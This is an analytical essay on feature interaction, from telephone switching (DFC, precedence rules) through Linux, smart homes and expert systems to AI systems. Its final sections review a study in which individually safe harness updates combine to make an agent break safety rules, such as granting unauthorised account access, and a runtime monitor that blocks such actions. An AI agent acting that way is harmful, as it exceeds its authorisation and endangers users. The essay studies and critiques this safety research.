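In DFC every feature is a box, a program that runs alongside the others. A telephone call becomes a chain of boxes joined by what Bond, Cheung and colleagues, in *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*, call "little telephone calls". A router assembles the chain one box at a time. Suppose Ana, who has call screening, dials Ben, who has voice mail and forwards his calls to Carla when he is busy:

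1. Ana's telephone sends a setup signal to the router, with her address as the source and Ben's as the target.
2. The router finds that Ana subscribes to call screening and sends the signal to a screening box.
3. Ben isn't on Ana's list, so the box continues the call by sending the signal back to the router. The signal carries a history, from which the router can tell that screening has had its turn.
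4. Ana has no other features, so the router goes on to Ben's. It follows the order of precedence and adds a voice-mail box, then a forwarding box.
5. With no features left, the router connects the last box to Ben's telephone.

If Ben's line is busy, a busy signal passes back along the chain and reaches the forwarding box first. That box calls Carla. The voice-mail box is notified only if Carla's telephone doesn't answer either, and it can then take a message. If the two boxes were in the opposite order, voice mail would take every call that found Ben busy, and forwarding would never act. An engineer can change this by editing the order of precedence, without changing the code of either feature.

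Zave's formula for telephone software, B + F1 + F2, did not define the plus sign. DFC does, and its boxes must follow rules that preserve the definition. A box with nothing to do must pass signals along so that its presence is unobservable. Every box must be able to do its own job without help and must not depend on what is at the other end of its connections, and the chain must still work without it. A box can influence the router only through tightly restricted changes to the setup signal, such as replacing the target address.

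These rules prevent accidents such as two features both acting on a busy line because neither programmer knew about the other's feature. A signal reaches the boxes one after another, and a box that acts on it decides what the next one receives. The rules also spare developers from having to add exceptions to the code of old features each time they add a new one.

AT&T used DFC to build the advanced features of CallVantage, its first public internet telephone service, which had 100,000 customers. Bond and colleagues report that they delivered 11 complex features, including ten-way calling and voice mail, within two months of starting. A typical call between two subscribers passed through about 20 boxes. Later releases went easily, and the feature code had very few bugs. Most maintenance work came from integrating the system with immature equipment around it, and the team used some boxes as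 adaptors to compensate for that equipment's faults. AT&T later used DFC to build its internal teleconferencing service, which carried millions of user minutes each working day.

The DFC system is the strongest evidence that an architecture for managing interactions could work at scale with paying customers. But this evidence comes from the people who invented and built the system, and they give no count of bugs and no comparison with a team that used another method. They also made their task easier by having a single team write or adapt the boxes and analyse the interactions while it was still defining the requirements. The team still had to decide how the features should interact, and DFC gave it a convenient place to put those decisions.

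Zave's list of papers, *About Feature Interaction*, describes feature interaction as a by-product of modular features and includes several kinds that a chain does not remove. If features send signals over the sound channel, as with keypad tones, one box in the chain can intercept a tone that another needs. Zave had a method for eliminating some of these interactions and left the rest to future work. She describes interactions that arise in the middle of a call, with several people or devices, as the most difficult and mysterious category. She was still publishing on them in 2011.

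Boxes can also conflict over media. One box may send an instruction to put Ana on hold while another sends one to connect her to a conference. Whether she should hear anything depends on both boxes, so Zave and Cheung had to design separate rules and a signalling protocol to combine such instructions.

Screening and forwarding still clash in the chain. By the time Ben's forwarding box replaces his address with Carla's, Ana's screening box has already approved the call. A designer could have the screening box check the new address, but would first have to decide whether Ana's wish or Ben's should take priority.

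Other engineers were slow to adopt DFC. Bond and colleagues describe it as "a radical and unpopular technology" from the point of view of the industry, including AT&T, because it puts modularity ahead of performance and the use of existing standards. They struggled throughout the project to make it faster and eventually reached speeds comparable to the alternatives. DFC later became part of the Java standard for servers that run internet telephone services.

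### Finding one order for one subscriber

Three features can be chained in six different orders, and the 15 named features in CallVantage in about 1.3 trillion. Engineers can avoid searching through every order by writing a rule such as "A comes before B" for each pair where the order matters, then building the chain by repeatedly adding a feature that doesn't have to come after any feature still to be added. This produces an order that satisfies every rule unless the rules form a circle.

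Sensible rules can do that. Suppose Ana is going on holiday and has call blocking, voice mail and a feature that forwards all her calls to a colleague. "Before" here means closer to the caller:

- Call blocking should come before voice mail. Otherwise voice mail treats a blocked call as unanswered, and the blocked caller can leave a message.
- Voice mail should come before call forwarding, so that it can take a message if the colleague doesn't answer.
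- Call forwarding should come before call blocking, because Ana wants her colleague to deal with everybody, including people on her own blocking list.

Each pair of Ana's features has a satisfactory order, and any two of the rules can be met together, but no order meets all three. An engineer who checked the features two at a time would approve every pair, even though no chain could contain them all as specified.

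The engineer could drop one of the rules or change a feature. If call blocking reported a refusal with its own event, it would no longer need to come before voice mail, and the order could be voice mail, forwarding, blocking. But the architecture was supposed to let engineers combine features without having to change them.

A subscriber who has only two of these features doesn't have this problem. Another may have all three but want blocked callers to stay blocked during the holiday, and then the rules don't form a circle. A company that sets one order of features for everybody avoids these questions by deciding for its customers.

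### What manufacturers wrote down

Most manufacturers appear to have done this. Engineers found the clashes, decided which feature would take precedence in each and documented the decision. The precedence rules in Cisco's 2011 switch manual came from decisions like the ones about Ana's chain, and so did Bellcore's specifications for older features.

In such a switch, the order may be spread through the code, and the manual describes its effects. In DFC, the order is stored as separate data that the router reads. An auditor can examine the manual or the data, but an auditor who has only the manual must also check whether the switch still behaves as described.

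The manuals are good evidence of ordinary practice, because manufacturers had little reason to make the method look cleverer than it was when writing for people who had to run the equipment. It is harder to judge from them how well the practice worked, because they don't record how the engineers found an interaction or how many customers ran into it first. A list of pairs also has no obvious place for a conflict among three features, like Ana's.

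Calder and colleagues speculate that run-time methods, which seemed promising, had not spread further because engineers had so far handled interactions pragmatically at design time and because the necessary changes to the network had cost too much. The manuals fit this explanation. As long as one manufacturer controlled most of the features on its switch, a careful list and a fixed order may have been cheaper than a run-time manager that had to make decisions during every call.

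### The verdict of the 2003 review

Keck and Kuehn surveyed the field up to 1998. Calder and colleagues reviewed it again after ten years of workshops and two contests, and asked whether the research had made any significant advance on the problem. Their review appeared in a 2003 volume of *Computer Networks*.

The review's pessimistic answer is that the problem was unresolved and researchers had so far failed. Few operational systems used run-time methods. Formal methods looked promising but had produced no clear solution. In the trials, researchers mostly looked for interactions they already knew about. Of the 18 software-engineering techniques in the review's summary, only four, including DFC, had been tried at industrial scale. Bellcore and the European project P509 proposed processes for handling interactions, but the papers proposing them reported no experimental results.

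Calder and colleagues then reject this answer as too simple, because the research had greatly improved understanding of the problem. Formal work, for example, had shown that adding features is fundamentally non-monotonic, so every method has to allow for this property.

Better understanding is a real result, though hard to measure, and these four researchers were judging work they had contributed to. Their account of the failures is more persuasive than their account of the progress because they had no incentive to exaggerate the failures.

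Researchers also had little access to what companies did, because manufacturers and operators were under commercial pressure and reluctant to discuss their methods. Calder and colleagues assume that industry had adopted some of the research, but they offer no evidence and admit that its impact is very hard to judge. The published literature would have looked much the same whether a company had privately solved much of the problem or was losing customers to it every week.

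The distribution of papers may also be misleading. The review counts roughly one publication on run-time techniques for every two on software engineering and four on formal methods, and describes this as puzzling given how promising the run-time techniques seemed. An academic can study a formal model with a computer and a description of a few features, but a run-time trial needs a network, so the ratio may reflect what researchers had access to more than which methods worked.

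### Competing suppliers and the move to run-time methods

In their review, Calder and colleagues predicted that run-time techniques would rapidly become more important. Deregulation was opening telephone networks to outside companies, which would compete to sell services, keep the details secret and continually introduce new services. A company could still check its own products against one another at design time. But services from different companies would first run together on the live network, where only a run-time method that needed no detailed knowledge of them could handle their interactions. Calder and colleagues were especially hopeful about negotiation, because internet telephony would let features communicate directly. They expected the best results from hybrids, in which design-time analysis supplies general rules to a run-time manager.

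Calder and colleagues forecast that secrecy between competing suppliers would make run-time detection necessary. CallVantage was an early test of this forecast. Its features ran on internet technology and combined during the call, as the forecast would suggest, but Bond and colleagues analysed their interactions at design time. One company supplied the advanced features, so the secrecy never arose. This doesn't refute the forecast, but it shows that moving telephony onto the internet was not enough to create the market of competing suppliers that the forecast assumed.

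A later trial came closer to their idea. Wang, Xu and Reiff-Marganiec, in *Online Detection of Feature Interactions of CPL Services*, built a run-time manager for features that subscribers or service providers write in CPL, a simple scripting language for internet telephony. They chose a run-time method for the reasons the review had given. The manager keeps one list of intended or permitted connections and another of forbidden ones. If Ana's script forbids calls to Carla, the pair (Ana, Carla) goes on the forbidden list. When Ben's forwarding then sends Ana's call to Carla, the same pair goes on the other list, and the manager reports an interaction.

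This catches the case that a search for shared events can miss, because the manager stores what Ana wanted even though her feature did nothing. It also detects forwarding loops by checking whether the resulting connection is the same as the original. In a test on VOCAL, an open-source telephone system, the manager found an interaction between call screening and call forwarding, the standard textbook pair. It ran on one server, checked at most two features at a time, and reported the clash without resolving it.

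The manager also had to read the scripts to determine what each feature was for. Wang and colleagues recommend run-time methods for markets in which companies keep such information private, but a competitor's feature would come without a readable script. The manager would then have to rely on messages alone, and Ana's screening feature sends none when it lets a call through. Several years after the forecast, this was still a laboratory trial on a known interaction, much like those the review had criticised.

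The Cisco manual shows that written precedence rules still existed in 2011. There is little public evidence for the forecast that competition would force telephone companies to adopt run-time detection. The public record is incomplete, though, because an operator that ran a run-time manager successfully might well have kept quiet about it.

Smartphones do combine software from competing suppliers. An owner can install apps from companies that have never heard of one another, and no engineer checks the combination beforehand. When Thüm's phone asked whether to make calls through Skype, it was in effect acting as a simple feature manager. Calder and colleagues had wondered who would be responsible when services from different companies clashed, and had listed users as one possibility. Thüm's phone left the decision to the user, but no one was there to answer the prompt.

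## Measurements in other rule-based and configurable software

Telephone networks had few signals, old code and, later, competing suppliers, which may have made feature interaction worse there than elsewhere. Thüm's baby monitor shows that the problem also occurs on a smartphone, but one case doesn't show how common it is. Researchers have since counted failures in medical devices, web servers and operating systems, and possible conflicts in smart homes. In 1982, builders of expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, were already looking for clashes between those rules.

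### Where the claim about pairs comes from

Many engineers assume that interactions usually involve only two features. Khoshmanesh, Yavuz and Lutz (2021), in *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications*, cite several studies to support this assumption, and their detection tool looks only for pairs. Early evidence came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began studying the question in 1999. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, nobody had previously investigated how often failures involve more than two factors.

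*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes the first large sample, which Wallace and Kuhn took from 15 years of US medical device recalls. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, only 109 had enough information to tell how many conditions had to coincide for the device to fail. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of these failures. Three needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example of a failure that needed two conditions, an altitude adjustment of 0 metres and a flow of less than 2.2 litres per minute.

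The 97% includes failures that a single condition triggered, so it overstates the share of interactions that are pairwise. Among failures that needed at least two conditions, more than 3 in 109 must have needed three or more. The conditions are also settings and input values, not features. The 233 recalls that Wallace and Kuhn had to leave out may have included more of the complicated failures, since these are presumably harder to describe.

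Results for other software were less reassuring. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of documented failures needed only one or two conditions to trigger them, so up to 30% needed three or more. Some of the higher counts may be overestimates, because the researchers made conservative assumptions when a report didn't make clear whether a condition mattered. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. Across all the software they reviewed, most failures needed only one condition, and none needed more than six.

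Three-way failures were therefore rare in the medical recalls, but not necessarily in the browser and the server. NIST warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. However, *Efficient Heuristics and Exact Methods for Pairwise Interaction Sampling* (2025) reports that most applications cover interactions among at most three features, probably because the number of tests grows so quickly as the combinations get larger.

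### How one test covers many pairs

The number of tests needed grows more slowly than the number of combinations to be covered. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values. The inputs form 190 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, which makes 19,000 combinations to cover. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 190 of these combinations. Covering all 19,000 takes at least 100 tests, and a set generated by one tool does it with 180. Groups of four inputs have 48,450,000 combinations, which about 20,000 tests might cover.

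The telephone contestants, by contrast, generally gave each pair of features its own configuration. Setting every input in each test also lets pairwise testing catch some interactions among three or more inputs by chance, since each test of the 20-input device includes 1,140 groups of three.

The method suits software whose inputs have a few distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events. Kuhn and colleagues warn that it may work less well for real-time software. Many telephone features fall outside these limits. For example, the clash between call waiting and three-way calling depends on whether Ana flashes before she hears the tone, so a test that only turns on both features may miss it.

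### Interactions inside working programs

The failures in these samples had already attracted somebody's attention. In 2011 it was still unclear how common interaction faults were in practice, as Garvin and Cohen (2011), in *Feature Interaction Faults Revisited*, pointed out. Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues, in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (2013), used their data on one program and looked at three others, counting a different kind of interaction in each:

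| Program | Features | What counted as an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, the core of an operating system | 9,102 | Code included only under a particular combination of features |
| BusyBox, a set of Unix utilities | 792 | A path between functions that exists only with several features |
| GCC, a compiler | 171 | A reported fault that needs a combination of options |
| Apache, a web server | 9 | A combination whose speed differs from the sum of its features' effects |

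Interactions among three or more features occurred in all four programs. Most involved ten features or fewer, but one condition in the Linux code involved 34. Interactions that a user could notice, as in GCC and Apache, were much less common than internal ones and seldom involved many features. This comparison is rough because the two kinds came from different programs.

Internal interactions are also often intended. If two features would otherwise clash, a programmer may add code that runs only when both are present and makes them work together. A count of internal interactions therefore shows where features interact, but not how many of those interactions are faults. Apel and colleagues also warn that mature programs provide incomplete evidence, since their developers may have resolved many interactions earlier. Counting all large interactions would require a method that finds every one,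 and no such method is practical for a program the size of Linux.

*GenTree* (2021) uses another measure, the combinations of options that make a program run each part of its code. Combinations of at most three options were enough for 74% coverage, and combinations of at most ten for 93%. Some options have to be set in a certain way before most of the program will run, so a long combination isn't necessarily subtle. But a tester who never tries that combination can't observe a failure in the code that requires it.

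Wanted behaviour can also require several features. Dubslaff and colleagues analysed a model of a mine pump with 11 features and 128 valid configurations. The pump is certain to end up permanently on or permanently off in only 28 of them. Every combination of features that guarantees this includes at least three.

### Faults in the Linux kernel

Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski, in *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2014), searched more than 400,000 code changes for fixes to bugs that occurred only in some configurations. They read the promising ones by hand and stopped at 42 bugs. They classified 30 as feature interactions and reported that 12 involved three or more features.

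It would be wrong to conclude that 40% of interactions in Linux involve more than two features. Abal and colleagues wanted a varied collection and explicitly rule out statistical conclusions from it. They also count features that have to be absent, as in their illustration:

1. A number x starts at 1.
2. If the feature INCR is present, the program adds 1 to x.
3. If the feature DECR is present, the program subtracts 1 from x.
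4. The program divides 2 by x.

With both features, or neither, x is 1 and the division works. With INCR alone, x is 2. With DECR alone, x is 0 and the program crashes. Abal and colleagues count two features, because the crash requires DECR to be present and INCR to be absent. Under the telephone definition this would not be an interaction, because DECR fails on its own. The choice of definition changes the result considerably. If one counts only features that must be present, 18 of the 42 bugs need at least two, and seven of those need three or more.

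Testers also need to consider absent features. Linux developers often test a configuration with as many features switched on as possible, which could expose 20 of the 42 bugs. Abal and colleagues propose testing configurations that each leave out one feature. Based on the conditions they list, this could expose 40 of the bugs if all the configurations were valid. It would take more than 10,000 tests, but the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of features.

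Thirty of the bugs involved at least one feature from outside the part of the kernel where the bug occurred, although most Linux developers work on a single part. A compiler would have caught 17 of the bugs, but they still got into the official code. Abal and colleagues conclude that the developers had compiled only configurations in which the bugs did not appear.

The number of features involved in a bug can also depend on how one describes it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code*, discuss a Linux error that occurs when three particular options are on. One option removes the declaration of a function, and the other two switch on code that uses it. This is a three-way interaction between options, but a conflict between only two sections of code. Their tool ranks configurations by the number of such conflicts.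 On a public collection of Linux bugs, it put the faulty configuration among the first three in 78% of cases, compared with 41.3% for an earlier method and 26.1% for a random order.

A bug in BusyBox resembles the violated assumptions in the Bellcore benchmark. Khoshmanesh and colleagues explain that BusyBox's file-listing command can sort its results and list folders within folders. The feature that lists folders within folders releases memory starting from the first entry in a chain, but sorting puts a different entry first, so some of the memory is never released.

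Their tool found 17 of 19 known unwanted interactions in three small programs without specifications of forbidden combinations. In a part of BusyBox with 139 features, it found one real dependency between features, which they did not consider a bug, and missed another at the same place in the code. So software with many features doesn't necessarily have many faults. But the tool looked only for features that use the same memory, so the result doesn't rule out other kinds of interaction.

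### Rules that meet in a room

Smart-home devices can interact without sharing memory or exchanging messages. Their owners often control them with rules of the form "if this, then that", each with a trigger and an action. Suppose Ana, who lives on the ground floor, has two:

- At five o'clock, turn on the heater, so that the flat is warm when she gets home.
- If the room is warmer than 26°C, open the window.

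On a cold day, the heater brings the room to 21°C and the second rule does nothing. On a mild day, this happens:

1. At five o'clock, the first rule turns on the heater.
2. The room, already at 23°C, warms to 27°C.
3. The second rule opens the window.
4. The window stays open until Ana comes home, and anyone passing can climb in.

Each rule does what she asked. The rules name different devices, so a program that looks for contradictory commands would find nothing. To detect the interaction, it would need a rule stating that a heater raises the temperature. To predict whether the window will open, it would also need data on the weather, the size of the room and the power of the heater. Without those details, a tool designed to avoid missing interactions will report every heater together with every rule about warmth, including many pairs that never cause trouble.

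Several tools look for such connections. HomeGuard, built for Samsung's SmartThings platform, covers three kinds of interference between apps: their actions contradict each other, one app's action triggers another app, or one app changes a condition that another checks. IoTMon, which Ding and Hu presented in 2018, focuses on physical connections like the one in Ana's flat. Among 185 official SmartThings apps, it found 162 chains of interaction through the physical surroundings, 37 of which Ding and Hu judged highly risky.

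A 2019 study using the tool iRuler tried to estimate how many homes might have a problem. It built plausible sets of rules using installation counts for 315,393 rules published on the IFTTT platform, and found at least the potential for a vulnerability in 66% of the sets. These homes were simulated, and real owners may choose rules that fit together better than a random selection of popular ones, or may have noticed a clash and deleted a rule.

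Neither count measures harm, because a pair of apps can conflict only if somebody installs both and the right circumstances arise. Some of the connections may also be useful, such as a motion sensor that turns on a lamp whose light causes the blinds to close. The medical recalls have the opposite limitation, because they cover only defects serious enough for a recall and leave out conflicts that never caused a reported problem. To estimate how often possible conflicts cause harm, researchers would have to record what happens in occupied homes over months, including how often the owners wanted the result.

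Owners may also misunderstand the rules they have chosen. In 2017 Yarosh and Zave published a study of people's mental models of smart locks with interacting features. Suppose one feature locks the front door at eleven and another unlocks it when a family member's phone comes near. If Ana's son comes home at five past eleven, she may assume that the door will lock again behind him. Whether it does depends on how the designer combined the features, and if she is wrong, the door stays unlocked all night. This is the kind of mode confusion that Bredereke found in the telephone examples, but with more serious consequences.

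### Weakening both requirements

Telephone engineers usually resolved a conflict between features by giving one of them precedence. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, call this "winner-takes-all" and propose slightly weakening the requirements of each conflicting feature instead. Their example is a drone carrying an organ for transplant. One feature flies the drone to the hospital in time, and another lands it at the nearest safe place if the battery falls below 10%. Turbulence drains the battery on the way. If the landing feature has precedence, the drone lands safely but the organ may expire.

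The method replaces the two conflicting requirements with weaker versions that the features can satisfy together. The drone could keep flying until the battery reaches 5%. Alternatively, it could slow down to save power and land only if the battery falls to 8%, which would delay the organ somewhat but raise the risk of a crash less than flying on to 5%.

The program needs to measure how far a requirement is from being met. Suppose a drone must stay above 5 metres, and its altitude at three successive moments is 6, 3 and 5.5 metres. At its lowest, the drone is 2 metres short, so the required minimum has to drop by slightly more than 2 metres for the drone to stay above it throughout. People set a limit on how far each requirement may drop, such as a minimum battery level of 5%. Within those limits, an optimisation program searches for the smallest change that removes the conflict.

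Chu and colleagues tested a prototype with four drone features in simulated flights and report that it resolved conflicts while the features still met their weakened requirements. Ana could similarly weaken a requirement at home by raising the temperature at which her window opens. This approach works best when a requirement includes an adjustable quantity, such as speed, temperature or time. A rule that Ana must never be connected to Carla can't be weakened slightly and still protect her, and a front door is either locked or unlocked. Somebody also has to decide beforehand how much safety a feature may give up.

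### Expert systems before the telephone workshops

Expert systems contain hundreds or thousands of "if, then" rules written with specialists' help. In 1982, ten years before the first feature interaction workshop, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe published a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. AI engineers had therefore met a version of the problem before the workshops, but after telephone engineers, who had struggled with call waiting and three-way calling in the early 1970s.

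The checker collected the rules that set the same quantity, such as a drug dose, in the same context, and made a table of every combination of their conditions. If one rule set the dose to 75% for patients with a low white-cell count, and another set it to 50% for patients who had recently had radiotherapy, the row for a patient with both conditions would contain two different doses, and the checker would report a conflict. It also reported duplicate rules, rules that a more general one made unnecessary, and combinations that no rule covered.

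This method finds clashes visible in the text of the rules. It is less suited to finding problems in chains, where one rule's conclusion becomes another rule's condition, because those rules set different quantities and end up in different tables. Such problems may appear only when the system processes a case.

Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, a rule-based program, to configure customers' computer orders. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that it had grown to about 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it had become increasingly difficult to change, so the company developed a new rule language to make it easier to maintain. With 6,200 rules there are about 19.2 million pairs. If half of the rules change in a year, about three quarters of those pairs contain at least one changed rule.

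XCON's rules also affected one another through the order in which they ran. Its language, OPS5, repeatedly found all the rules whose conditions held and chose one to apply. It gave priority to rules that matched more recent information and rules with more specific conditions. An engineer could therefore add an exception without editing the general rule, just as a telephone designer could add a busy treatment with a higher priority. But the new rule could also displace an old one in cases the engineer hadn't considered. The engineer could tell that two rules might compete by comparing them, but which one applied could depend on what the system had just recorded, so the engineer had to run the system to find out.

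A later study tested NASA's Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Kuhn and colleagues report that tests covering every pair of input values detected more than 80% of the bugs that affected whether the planner found a plan and whether the plan was correct, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces. The study didn't establish how many conditions had to combine to trigger the missed bugs, so tests of larger combinations might have found them, or the bugs might have depended on something other than the input values.

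## Experiments on AI systems assembled from separately tested parts

The ONCOCIN checker could compare two rules because people had written both as conditions and conclusions. A trained model contains no such rules. It turns a photograph into words, or words into a sentence, by calculating with millions or billions of learned numbers. Researchers therefore usually study how two models affect each other by running them together and examining the output.

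### A corrected detector and a worse caption

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this with a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three parts, which its developers trained separately:

1. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the photograph, with a score for each. It knows only the 1,000 most common words in its training captions.
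2. A language model, which never sees the photograph, builds likely sentences from those words and passes on the best 500.
3. A reranker compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

In one case, the photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector's list wrongly included "computer". Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead.

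Correcting one part of a system can make the whole system perform worse, which Nushi and colleagues call "non-monotonic error". This can happen when developers have tuned a later part to compensate for an earlier part's usual mistakes, because the later part then relies on those mistakes. Automatic callback similarly depended on a busy line being unable to take another call.

To find out how often corrections helped, the researchers paid people to correct each part's output for 1,000 photographs. They fed the corrected output back into the system and had people judge the new captions.

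| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the detector therefore helped on average, and the teddy bear was an exception. Correcting only the detector's activities did not help, partly because the language model could not build sensible sentences from some of the correct words, producing, for example, "A woman holding an office". However, the drop of 0.7 percentage points was only seven photographs and could be chance. The gains from correcting each part alone add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting all three together, so on average the parts interfered with one another very little.

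A component-level audit would still have been a poor guide to what needed fixing. Improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, even though more than half of the objects on the detector's lists were wrong and the designers had assumed that work on the detector would help most.

### Two safe updates to one agent

Many newer systems also act, so their failures can do more harm than a bad caption. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to make a payment. Its harness consists of the memory, prompts, skills and tools around the model, and some harnesses now update these parts automatically from experience. The preprint *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two updates that are safe separately can make an agent unsafe together. Its experiments used no attacks or deliberately harmful updates.

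An example involving a bank account illustrates the problem. An agent follows the rule that members of an authorised group may use the accounts on a list. The prompt contains the names of the group's members, and the memory contains the list of accounts.

1. An update to the prompt adds Bob to the group. The account at BoA is not on the list, so Bob cannot use it.
2. A separate update to the memory adds the BoA account to the list. If Bob is not in the group, he still cannot use it.
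3. With both updates in place, Bob is in the group and the account is on the list, so the agent lets him use it.

Neither update mentions the other, and the rule has not changed. An auditor who read the rule and both updates might notice that Bob now has access, but could not tell from the text whether he should have it. Whoever added him may have meant him to use every account, including future ones, or only those on the list that day. Zave's example of the forwarded calls had the same difficulty.

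The experiment applies the test from feature interaction theory by running the agent rather than by formal proof. For each user request, the researchers ran the harness with neither update, with each update alone, and with both, keeping the model and everything else the same.

A case was eligible only if the agent was safe with the original harness, and was both safe and still able to do its task with each update alone. Otherwise, an update that was dangerous by itself would have inflated the count of failures, and an update that stopped the agent from doing anything would have counted as safe. In eligible cases, the researchers counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule only with both updates, and if its tool calls and their effects confirmed this.

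The updates came from four published methods, one each for memory, prompts, skills and tools. The language model was always Qwen3-32B. The researchers took their tasks from three existing collections of safety tests:

| Collection | Cases run | Eligible | Failures | Failures per eligible case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking only) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
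| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

The 600 AgentDojo cases are similar to one another. They use 60 versions of one kind of request, in which a customer wants a refund calculated. Every case combines the same tool update with one of ten others, so the 22 failures come from at most ten different pairs of updates. The Agent-SafetyBench sample has only 11 cases. Even if they were independent, two failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 2% to about 50%.

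Agent Security Bench gives the broadest sample, with 47 tasks for ten agents in fields such as law, medicine and aerospace. Each agent received a new tool that could do something consequential, such as shut down a system, but its tasks did not authorize it to use the tool. Before the main comparison, the researchers tested each agent with no update and with only one in place. They rejected 61 of 235 packages of updates because the agent failed its task or used the new tool in these tests.

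Zhang and colleagues state that they are not estimating how common such failures are in any deployed system. The rates support this caution, because much of the difference between them comes from the eligibility rule. Failures make up 3.7%, 1.1% and 1.4% of all cases run, which are much closer together than the rates among eligible cases. On AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 cases were excluded because the original harness or one of the updates alone already had a problem. Checking updates one at a time would therefore have caught many problems, although the paper does not separate the unsafe cases from those in which the agent merely failed its task.

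Some of the failures may also be due to chance, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. If an agent misused its new tool in 1.5% of runs regardless of its other updates, about 1.5% of eligible cases would fail in the run with both updates, which is the rate on Agent Security Bench. Inspecting the tool calls confirms what the agent did in that run, but not that it would do it again. Repeated runs of the same version would have been the obvious way to check, but the paper reports none.

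Even with these limits, the experiment suggests that auditing components separately can miss safety failures. In 43 cases, an auditor who tested each update alone on the same request would have approved both, but the agent broke a safety rule when it had both. It is not known how many of these failures would recur, or would occur with another language model.

### Failures that need three updates

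Testing every pair would not have caught every failure either. Zhang and colleagues also tested groups of three updates, which required eight versions of the harness for each case: one with no updates, three with a single update, three with a pair, and one with all three. A group was eligible only if the agent was safe and did its task in each of the first seven versions, so any failure in the eighth was an irreducible three-way interaction.

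Failures occurred in 15 of 138 eligible cases on AgentDojo (10.9%) and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench (0.5%). The results exclude Agent-SafetyBench because it had only nine eligible cases. The AgentDojo failures are again similar, since all 15 combine the same memory update and the same tool update with one of nine prompt updates.

These results seem to contradict the belief that interactions among more than two factors are rare. In the medical device recalls, only 3 of 109 failures needed more than two conditions, but 18 of the 61 failures that Zhang and colleagues found (about 30%) needed three updates.

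But the two percentages measure different things. The recall percentage comes from failures found in use, while Zhang and colleagues' percentage depends on how many pairs and groups of three they chose to run. If they had run ten times as many pairs, the three-way share would probably have been much smaller. Their eligibility rule also excluded single-cause failures, which the recall figures include. Finally, an update is not the same as a condition, since one change to a prompt can contain several instructions.

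It is fairer to compare the rates within the experiment. A group of three failed somewhat less often than a pair on AgentDojo, and about a third as often on Agent Security Bench. Three-way failures were still too common for an auditor to ignore, so an auditor can't cite the medical devices to justify testing only pairs in an agent. This doesn't show that agents are worse than other software, since as many as 30% of failures in some programs needed three or more conditions.

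The number of combinations grows quickly. If a harness has n memories, n prompts and n tools, there are 3n² pairs of items of different kinds and n³ triples with one item of each kind. The total is 1,300 combinations for n = 10 and 1,030,000 for n = 100. Adding one memory to the harness with n = 100 creates another 10,200.

Even these totals leave out clashes between two items of the same kind, much as a list of feature pairs leaves out clashes between two copies of call waiting. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Shang and others in which individually harmless skills made an agent perform worse when combined.

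### A monitor that checks some of the combinations

Since nobody can test a million combinations after each update, Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that, in telephone terms, combines a filter with a feature manager. It works like this:

1. The monitor keeps a record of which items in the harness have acted together or might do so. The record is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join three or more items.
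2. When an update adds an item, the monitor looks at nearby links and proposes new combinations that include it.
3. A smaller language model discards the combinations that seem implausible.
4. While the agent works, the monitor notes which items are active. Once all the items in a recorded combination are active, it checks the agent's next action before that action takes effect, and blocks it if it is unsafe.

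The researchers compared the monitor with checking every action and with two published methods, SHE and HarnessLens. SHE tests the whole harness again after an update, and HarnessLens tests selected changes. The table gives the number of failures that remained:

| Method | AgentDojo (157 cases) | Agent-SafetyBench (11) | Agent Security Bench (1,243) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| Checking every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
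| SHE | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| HarnessLens | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| The new monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The monitor checked between 20% and 34% of actions and added about 20 to 33 seconds to each task. Checking every action added 80 to 140 seconds.

These are good results, but the monitor decided whether an action was unsafe using the same safety criteria that the researchers used to count failures. An operator would have to write such criteria, and the Lutess team's experience suggests that many of the mistakes would occur at that step. The researchers also chose one of the monitor's settings, how far it looks for nearby links, after comparing three values on the same AgentDojo cases.

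The published comparison covers only pairs of updates. Zhang and colleagues chose a hypergraph because it can represent three-way interactions, but they don't report how the monitor performed on the 18 three-way failures.

It is also unclear how much useful work the monitor prevents. With the monitor, the agent completed its task in 59% of the eligible AgentDojo cases. It had completed the task in all of these cases with each update alone, so the failures must come from combining the updates, from the monitor or from chance. The paper doesn't report the completion rate with both updates and no monitor, which would help to separate these explanations.

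### Readable principles that conflict

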